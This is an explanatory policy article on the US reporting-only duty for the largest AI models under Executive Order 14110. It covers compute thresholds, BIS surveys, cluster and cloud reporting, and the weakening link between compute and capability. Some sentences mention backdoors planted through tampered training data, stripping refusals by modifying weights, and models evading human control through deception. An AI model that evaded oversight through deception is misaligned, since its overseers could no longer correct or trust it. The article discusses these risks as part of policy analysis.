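# Reporting-Only Obligations for Dual-Use Foundation Models in United States Policy

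## What is a reporting-only obligation?

A reporting-only obligation is a legal duty to give a government information about an activity, with no duty to get permission or pass a test first. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States federal government applied such a duty to the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Joe Biden created it through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

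In early 2024, a company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) had to report to the Commerce Department. The order covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so a plan to train one was enough to trigger the requirement. The company had to tell the department that it intended to train the model and how it would protect the work from theft and tampering, and later what its safety tests had found. It could go ahead without waiting for a reply, and the order gave the department no power to refuse.

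The department gave the task to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls and surveys defense-related industry. On January 26, 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a standing version of the survey in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report quarterly on training runs planned for the following six months.

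Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the limits of the duty within days of the order. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), he observed that companies did not need regulatory approval before deploying a model. The order also left open what would happen if officials read a company's report and judged the company's safety measures inadequate.

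### Models, weights and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a prominent example when the order appeared. The order used a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

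Parameters are the numbers that make up a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly exposing the model to large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters so that it learns from the data. The order calls the learned parameters "model weights". Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or modify the model without its developer. Scharre put the cost of training a foundation model at tens of millions of dollars, but the cost of modifying a finished one at as little as a few hundred. Modification can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A government worried about misuse therefore has reason to ask who holds the weights and how well they guard them.

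Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs in training a model, while speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in a week would therefore take about 530,000 of these chips.

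A developer can do this sum before training starts, because it has to decide in advance how large the model will be, how much data to use, and how many chips to run for how long. Nobody can measure the model's abilities at that stage, because testers need a trained model to find out whether it can discover flaws in software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Forecasts help only a little. Researchers have found statistical regularities, called "scaling laws", that link more training compute to lower prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. But these laws describe average error, and a particular dangerous skill may appear earlier or later than the average suggests. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, wrote about the order that it is difficult to predict exactly when new kinds of ability will emerge.

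This difference in timing explains why the order used compute to decide who had to report. Heim and Koessler defend using compute as a first filter, to decide which models are reported to the government and which deserve closer evaluation. They consider it a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, so a compute threshold will capture some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They would generally let the evaluations determine what safeguards the developer must adopt. The order included the first filter but no second stage in which test results changed a company's obligations.

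### Reporting, testing and licensing

Once a model meets a trigger, the duties a law attaches to it can range from light to heavy. The table defines three tiers of duties.

| | What the developer must do | What the government may do in response | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting tier** | Give the government specified information | Ask further questions and penalize a failure to answer; any action against the model itself needs some other legal power | Before, during or after the activity, which does not have to wait |
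| **Testing tier** | Evaluate the model to a set standard, or submit it to someone else's evaluation | Reject an inadequate evaluation and, where the law provides for it, demand changes | Usually before release, sometimes again afterwards |
| **Licensing tier** | Obtain permission | Grant, refuse or withdraw permission, or attach conditions to it | Before the activity, which is unlawful until permission arrives |

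BIS's ordinary industry surveys are an example of the reporting tier outside AI. The agency asks companies in a sector important to national defense about their employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. A manufacturer fills in the form and continues production as usual. Officials use the answers to see, for instance, whether the country is losing the capacity to make some component, and any remedy requires a separate decision. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, then the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, presented the AI reports as an extension of this practice.

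Car safety regulation is the familiar example of the testing tier. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. The European Union's AI Act belongs to the same tier. Heim and Koessler write that under the Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, and must also evaluate the model and reduce the large-scale risks it finds.

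The text of the 2023 order required companies to hand over the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, the requirement covered the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", and a company that had conducted none could truthfully say so. The order can be mistaken for a testing law. Heim and Koessler's introduction lists red-teaming itself among the order's requirements, although their summary describes the order correctly.

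Voluntary testing is another separate category, because a company may decline it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models through voluntary agreements. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements provide for evaluations before release. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and NIST's website now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name is in line with Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) described the order's effects at another agency in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

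Medicines are the standard example of the licensing tier. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) draws the comparison with AI and cites Anderljung and colleagues' proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* to require a license to develop or deploy the most advanced models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* notes that licensing is difficult to set up because it needs a dedicated agency and either clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluating a product before it reaches the market. A licensing tier for AI would therefore probably include a testing tier. The brief adds that many of the same difficulties affect registration, disclosure and auditing.

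American law has several names for advance permission. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. It also states that its provisions on those models authorize no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". All three terms belong in the table's licensing tier, because under each of them a developer who hears nothing from the government must wait.

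### Who receives the information, and when

"Disclosure" is used loosely in debates about AI. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts possible AI laws by how strictly they constrain developers, and its lightest category includes disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Grouping these by burden makes sense because none of them lets anyone block a release, but they differ greatly in who receives information and what they learn.

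The 2023 duty called for confidential reports to the government. BIS committed to protecting the companies' answers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid. A company can tell an official how it secures its model weights, while publishing the same description would help a thief. However, nobody outside the government can check the report or notice what it omits.

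A duty to publish, by contrast, lets researchers, journalists, customers and rivals compare what the developer has released with how the model behaves, but the developer has strong reason to leave out details that would help a competitor or an attacker. A government can also test models without publishing the findings. CAISI used to make its assessments of AI systems public, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had stopped.

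An incident-notice duty requires a developer to report only after something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for serious incidents involving the largest models. Incident notices provide evidence about real failures, which plans and laboratory tests cannot, but they arrive too late to prevent the failures they describe. The reporting provisions of the 2023 order contained no express duty to report incidents or publish anything.

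### Orders, rules and statutes

How long a reporting duty lasts depends heavily on the kind of legal instrument that creates it. A statute, which is a law passed by Congress, binds federal agencies, and a new president cannot change it without Congress.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute grants a general power to issue them. An order has the effect of law only where the president is using a power that the Constitution confers or that Congress has delegated. Most orders instruct officials, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, found Biden's order noteworthy because it also placed obligations on private companies, which made the source of the power important. Biden relied on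 the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial readiness for national defense. Congress had delegated power to the president, who directed the secretary of commerce to place the obligations on companies.

Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this with a requirement that federal contractors tell their employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it by order in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009.

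Rules are harder to undo once an agency has finished them. To make a rule, an agency generally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them and then publishes a final rule, which in most cases takes effect at least 30 days later. A proposed rule is not binding, and a new administration may be able to stop an unfinished rule immediately on taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), which adds that presidents who replace one from the other party have routinely frozen rules in progress. A final rule stays in force until the agency repeals it, which generally requires the same steps as making it. However, an agency can skip the comment stage if it shows "good cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, and Congress can use a fast-track procedure to strike down a rule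 that an outgoing administration completed in its last months.

When Trump took office in January 2025, the AI reporting duty rested on an executive order and a proposed rule, both of which a new president can stop alone. He could not repeal the Defense Production Act alone, because it is a statute.

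## What did the 2023 executive order make companies report?

In July 2023, three months before President Biden signed the order, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models more powerful than any then on the market before releasing them. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

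Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 made some earlier voluntary commitments compulsory. Companies had to tell the government about their testing and security, but the order did not require the testing they had promised. The section also covered owners of very large computing clusters and, through a planned rule, cloud companies with foreign customers.

### Training, weights and test results

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring developers to provide, "on an ongoing basis", "information, reports, or records" about three subjects.

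The first thing a company had to report was any current or planned activity "related to training, developing, or producing" a dual-use foundation model. The company also had to describe the physical and digital protections that kept the training process safe from tampering. An intruder who altered the training data could, for example, plant a behavior that appears only when a user types a particular phrase, and the developer might release the model without noticing. BIS gave a military reason for asking when it proposed its standing rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register. It wrote that the government would find it difficult to rely on a model without knowing that the model could withstand attempts to disable or manipulate it.

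Second, a company had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Ownership and possession can differ because a developer may store its weights on a cloud company's servers or license a copy to a partner that runs the model itself. Complete answers would have shown officials every organization from which the weights could be stolen. The order set no minimum level of security, so a company with poor protection could comply by describing it accurately.

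The third subject is red-team testing. Companies had to report how their finished models performed in tests based on guidance from NIST. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's results or strengthened its security. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write the guidance. In the meantime, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run in four areas:

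- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them
- whether it could use software or tools to "influence real or virtual events"
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

The third area is the vaguest. It plausibly covers a model that can send messages, move money or operate equipment through other programs.

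All four areas have close counterparts in the July commitments, in which the companies agreed to give significant attention to weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication in their testing. The government was therefore asking for results that the leading developers had already promised to produce. The commitments also named chemical and radiological risks, and social harms such as discrimination, which were not on the order's interim list.

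The companies' results would have been difficult to compare. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), an Associated Press report, said that the companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. One developer might give novices a week to work on a biology problem with its model, while another might run a multiple-choice quiz, and both would have results to report on biological weapons. BIS still listed the same four areas in September 2024, after NIST's deadline had passed.

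BIS also added a subject that is not in the order. Its September notice lists four things that the order "mandates", the last being "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. This addition would have let officials ask about almost anything, including dangers that nobody had thought of in 2023.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order defines a dual-use foundation model by five criteria. The model is trained on broad data and generally uses self-supervision, meaning it learns by predicting parts of raw data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people labeling examples. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security,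 or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. They overlap only partly with the four areas of testing.

| Example danger in the definition | Nearest area in the interim list of test results |
|---|---|
| Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Biological weapons only |
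| Enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets | Software vulnerabilities and exploits |
| Permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | Self-replication or propagation, which is related but does not require deception |
| No direct counterpart | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |

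The interim list did not expressly require a company to report test results showing that its model deceived the people supervising it or could help someone make a nerve agent. The order itself gives both as examples of serious dangers.

A model met the definition even if its users received it with technical safeguards meant to stop them from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refused to discuss pathogens was therefore treated like the same model without the refusals. This makes sense if the government was worried about theft, because a thief with the weights can easily remove the refusals. It also fits the definition's phrase "could be easily modified". The company still had to describe the safeguards in its report, alongside its test results.

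### Abilities in the definition, compute in the trigger

The last part of the definition depends on what a model can do, which a developer cannot establish before training it. Yet the order also applied to companies that only intended to build such a model. It dealt with this problem by referring to "potential" dual-use foundation models and by telling the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. Until Commerce did so, companies had to report on "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

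These interim conditions match the definition of a dual-use foundation model poorly. A model trained with half of 10^26 operations might meet every part of the definition, including the dangerous abilities, and still not have to be reported. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may fail two parts of the definition, because it has far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and no use outside biology, yet the biological condition would cover it.

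The wording also leaves unclear whether a model must meet both the definition and the compute condition, or only the compute condition. If both are required, a company planning a run of 10^27 operations could argue that it owed no report because it expected a harmless result, an argument that fails if compute alone is enough. BIS's September 2024 notice in the Federal Register supports both readings. Its introduction describes requirements for "dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions", which implies that both conditions apply. The proposed regulation would have applied to any training run above 10^26 operations, without mentioning abilities.

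The reporting requirement is more workable if read as depending on compute alone, because a company can calculate compute before training and an official can check the figure. On that reading, the definition of a dual-use foundation model explains why the government wanted the reports and what they should discuss, but has little effect on who must file them.

### Computing clusters

The order separately required companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" to report if they acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". A university or a data center operator could therefore owe a report without training a model. The interim condition covered machines in a single data center, linked by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

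The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order did not require reports on what the machines were doing, who was renting them or how well they were protected. A developer that owned a cluster had to make both kinds of report.

Even this limited information could have served as a check on the developers. A cluster of that size is physically large and hard to hide. If officials knew of one but no reported training run accounted for its use, they had reason to ask questions.

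### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can rent a computing cluster from an American cloud company. Under this arrangement, called "infrastructure as a service," the customer runs its own software on the provider's hardware. Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring these providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

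The order called for cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model would count if its training required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 condition. Providers would also have to collect and report the same information from foreign resellers of their services. Otherwise a customer could avoid the report by renting through a middleman. This part of the order rested on the president's emergency economic powers, not the Defense Production Act.

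Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the plan more broadly on January 26, 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, she said cloud companies would have to tell the government whenever a "non-U.S. entity" used their machines to train a large language model.

Commerce published its proposal three days later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would report the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. They would not have to report the model's test results or the security of its weights, which a company renting out computers would rarely know.

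The proposed definition of a reportable model was broad. It covered any model that could aid or automate some aspect of malicious cyber activity and that either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". Examples of such activity included finding software vulnerabilities, writing disinformation and tricking people into giving up passwords. Commerce would publish the exact technical conditions later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that a broad definition could lead to reports on nearly every foreign party training an AI model.

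Providers would also have had to judge what their customers were doing. *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, quotes the trigger as a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of such a model. The duty would have applied when the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction, which the proposal defined to include awareness of a high probability. A provider that deliberately avoided finding out would have counted as knowing. Intentional violations could have brought criminal penalties.

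Commerce did not know how many companies the proposal would affect, so it gave a range of 25 to 1,837. The lower figure was the number of main providers. The upper figure added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a Census Bureau tally, though the department did not expect the proposal to affect most of them.

The proposal also carried out an order President Trump signed in January 2021, which called for cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. That order also allowed the commerce secretary to prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or countries in response to malicious cyber activity. The cloud plan therefore combined a reporting duty with a power to cut off access. The reporting duties on American developers and cluster owners came with no such power.

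Section 4.2(c) only required the Commerce Department to propose regulations, so the proposal did not yet require any provider to report. The department accepted comments until April 29, 2024.

### The survey of January 2024

The duties on developers took effect. BIS dates its mandatory survey to January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Raimondo discussed it the same day at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump summarized her as saying that the answers were meant to give the government key information about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects and about their safety testing.

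Accounts of the timing differ slightly. On January 29, Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that Commerce planned to send the requests "soon". Raimondo told him that companies would have 30 days to respond, and that a company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag for me". *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a White House fact sheet released the same day, stated that agencies had already used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, but did not mention a survey. In September, after BIS had published its proposed rule, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that the January announcement "now appears" to have meant an initial mandatory survey. The firm's note also appeared on Mondaq as *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*.

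BIS has described the recipients only as companies it had "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. BIS chose whom to ask, so it presumably sent no questions to developers it overlooked. The description also omits organizations that owned a large cluster but built no models, although the order applied to them too.

The survey's questions are known only in outline. BIS wrote that it had used the survey to collect information "responsive to" the order's requirements for developers and clusters, which suggests that the questions followed the order's list. Models trained on biological sequences may have been an exception, because BIS wrote in September that a separate survey would address them.

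At least some companies responded, since BIS's September notice refers to "companies that completed the survey". The fullest official statement came a month later. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* says that developers had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. It does not mention how they protected their model weights, one of the order's three subjects.

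Officials said much more about what they hoped to learn than about their findings. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak in January that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". A single survey could not provide that assurance for models finished after companies had answered it. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release on the proposed rule. Raimondo said in the release that regular reports "would help us keep pace" with new developments. None of the three officials quoted in the release, including Raimondo, cited a finding from the pilot.

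Public testimony to Congress added little. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2024, Thea Kendler, then the Commerce assistant secretary for export administration, said that the Defense Production Act let BIS issue "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" to industry and that these surveys informed its use of export controls (*Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026). Her opening statement did not mention the AI survey.

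None of these official accounts names a recipient, counts the responses, reproduces a question or describes a result. No questionnaire or summary of the answers is known to have been published elsewhere. The public record therefore does not show whether every company replied, whether BIS challenged an answer, or whether any report changed a decision.

BIS's promise of confidentiality partly explains this silence. With so few developers, even a summary might have revealed which companies' answers it contained. It is harder to see why the government could not say how many companies had replied.

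The closest available figure is BIS's September 2024 estimate that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. By then, the 30 days that Raimondo had described were long past. An outsider could not have told whether BIS kept the range wide to protect the companies or was still uncertain after its survey about which companies exceeded the thresholds.

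## What does the 10^26 trigger measure, and which models does it catch?

The 10^26 trigger is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, nearly all of these operations come from repeating one step, in which the computer multiplies a number passing through the model by a parameter and adds the product to a running total. Anyone who knows how many parameters the model has and how much text it was trained on can therefore estimate its training compute with a short multiplication.

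### Estimating a training run

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. The computer then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The standard estimate adds the two:

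training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 operations per token and reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula counts only *active* parameters, because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. A model with ten trillion parameters that uses one trillion of them on each token takes roughly as much compute to train as a model with one trillion in total.

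Meta is one of the few large developers to have published both a model's parameter count and the amount of text used to train it. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. To cross the 10^26 trigger with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as many tokens.

When a developer publishes neither figure, outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's rated speed, the length of the training run, and utilization, which is the share of the rated speed the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, so 40 percent is a reasonable working figure.

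### What counts as an operation

The Federal Register text of the order counts "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with a limited number of digits and an exponent. The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers.

Chips can perform a multiplication and an addition in a single step, called a multiply-accumulate. This step counts as two operations, one for each calculation, and chip makers also count it this way when they rate their products. Counting it as one would halve every total, and the trillion-parameter model could then train on 33 trillion tokens before its developer had to report. The word "assignment" is harder to apply because, read literally, it would add an operation whenever the computer stored a number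 in memory, which the standard estimates don't count.

The trigger also doesn't depend on precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Developers long trained models mainly with 16-bit numbers, and many now do part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but roughly twice as fast to process on most recent chips. A developer who makes this switch without changing the model or the training text performs the same number of operations in about half the time, so in a month the same machines can do about twice as many operations that count toward the trigger.

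BIS's October 2023 rules on chip exports multiply a chip's operations per second by the bit length of each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The executive order doesn't adjust for bit length, so two training runs with the same number of operations can differ considerably in how much work the hardware did.

### From operations to machines

A cluster that just meets the order's hardware trigger, 10^20 operations per second, could perform the 10^26 operations needed to train the smallest reportable model in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, at full speed. At 40 percent utilization, training would take 29 days.

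The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the chip and the precision. The table's figures are 10^20 divided by Nvidia's rated speeds for three generations of chip. They exclude the higher ratings Nvidia gives for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers.

| Nvidia chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 101,000 | about 51,000 | no 4-bit mode |
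| B200 | about 44,000 | about 22,000 | about 11,000 |
| Rubin | about 25,000 | about 5,700 | about 2,900 |

The order refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for training AI, but does not specify a numerical precision. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would fall below the cluster trigger at 16 bits and exceed it at 8. Because developers do train at 8 bits, the better reading is that the cluster's owner had to report. The choice of precision matters more for newer chips. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the smallest reportable Rubin cluster would have 25,000 chips at 16 bits but fewer than 6,000 at 8.

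A company could also train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. At half the capacity that triggers cluster reporting and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes 58 days, an ordinary length for a large training run. The order also covers only machines in a single data center whose network links carry more than 100 gigabits per second, so a developer could divide a training run among several smaller sites without having to report any of them as a cluster. BIS proposed a revised cluster definition in 2024. Officials who hoped to find unreported training runs through cluster reports would have missed some of the places where those runs could happen.

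The hardware trigger is also now small compared with the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them, estimates that global AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s. At 16 bits, that is enough for roughly 200 clusters that each just reach the trigger. If all of it were used for one training run at 40 percent utilization, the run would reach 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours.

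### Where the number came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. A few months earlier, in July 2023, the policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, had used the figure as an example of where a regulator might set a threshold. It is not publicly known whether the White House took the number from that paper.

The most plausible explanation for the 10^26 trigger is that officials wanted a round number above the training compute of every existing model. OpenAI has never disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 among models above 10^25 operations, and the usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25, which would put the trigger at around five times GPT-4's training compute.

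The 10^26 trigger exempted models already in use and applied to the next generation, as the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 had. The training compute of the largest models was then growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, developers would need only about a year to go from GPT-4's level to the trigger.

The order treated the 10^26 threshold as provisional and told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that the department expected to revise the conditions as the technology advanced, but it proposed keeping 10^26 for general models.

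### Models above the trigger

For most of the time the order was in force, no released model was clearly above 10^26. The first was probably xAI's Grok 3, which outside estimates put at several times the trigger. It came out in February 2025, about four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Much of its training happened while the order was in force, so xAI would have owed reports on it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released later that month, was probably above the trigger too.

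Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that any regulation with a fixed compute trigger would have to handle many models or raise the trigger over time. BIS estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its triggers. An agency that can read 15 companies' reports closely might not be able to do the same for 200 models, many of which would be well behind the best by then.

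These counts depend on the accuracy of outsiders' estimates. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of developers known to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. For less-known developers, it searched for models whose test scores matched those of the weaker models already on its list. Comparing scores is a sensible way to find candidates, but it assumes that models with similar abilities took similar amounts of compute. A developer with unusually efficient methods would appear to have used more compute than it did.

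Anthropic appears to be such a developer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. He said some of these models advanced the frontier, meaning the best performance then available. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

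Readers immediately asked what the figure covered. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had confirmed that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov lowered his earlier guess that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He also pointed out that Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26.

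Anthropic, which has the training logs, says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations. If the federal trigger had still been in force, the company would not have had to report on those models, though it probably would have had to report on its largest ones. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and remain below the threshold.

### How ability grows without more training compute

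Developers keep finding better ways to train models, such as using cleaner data and designs that learn more from each token. Epoch AI measures the effect by combining many tests into one score of ability and comparing it with the compute behind each model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later. The rate is uncertain and surely differs between abilities, but even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, the same ability would take less than 4 × 10^24 operations after three years.

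In a LessWrong reply, Nesov applies the same reasoning to Claude. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods developed since then make training three times as efficient, a developer using those methods could match it with 10^26 operations, right at the trigger. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how a model could go unreported even though it matches one that its developer would have had to report a year earlier.

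Reinforcement learning is a second route. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer gives it problems to solve, scores its attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. It can take much less computation than the first stage. When a model with a trillion active parameters writes an attempt, each token takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, and learning from that token takes roughly another 6 × 10^12. A trillion tokens of practice would take about 8 × 10^24 operations, or 8 percent of the trigger.

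The order's phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" naturally includes this work, so a developer would have had to add it to the total. But the trigger counts an operation used for practice the same as any other, even if it adds much more ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of abilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning and of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Hardware and data also improved in those years, so the timing does not prove the cause.

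OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI uses the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as its example of a typical year's progress at the frontier.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model gains much of the large model's skill without repeating its training. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, some of them written by a larger model. Its own training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the trigger. The order did not settle whether a developer had to count the compute used to produce the training text or to train the larger model. If one company had trained both models, the government would have received a report on the larger one, but a company that distilled somebody else's model would have had nothing to report.

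Finally, a user can get more from a finished model by letting it run longer. It can write out more reasoning, try several solutions and choose the best, or work on a task as an agent for hours. None of this changes the model's training compute. Ten thousand copies working together on a software system might find flaws that one copy would miss, but they count as one model under the trigger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

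These routes also reinforce one another. A developer can train a small model on a large model's long reasoning, and the small model then reaches the same answers with less computation. Training compute still contributes to a model's capability, but by 2026 it was a much weaker predictor of how capable a particular model was than it had been in 2023.

### The case for a compute trigger, and the case against

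Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter because it has practical advantages besides being known in advance. An outsider can roughly check the figure against the company's chips and electricity use. Compute is also expensive, so a high trigger excludes small companies and universities without a separate exemption. And a developer who uses less compute to avoid the trigger usually has to accept a weaker model.

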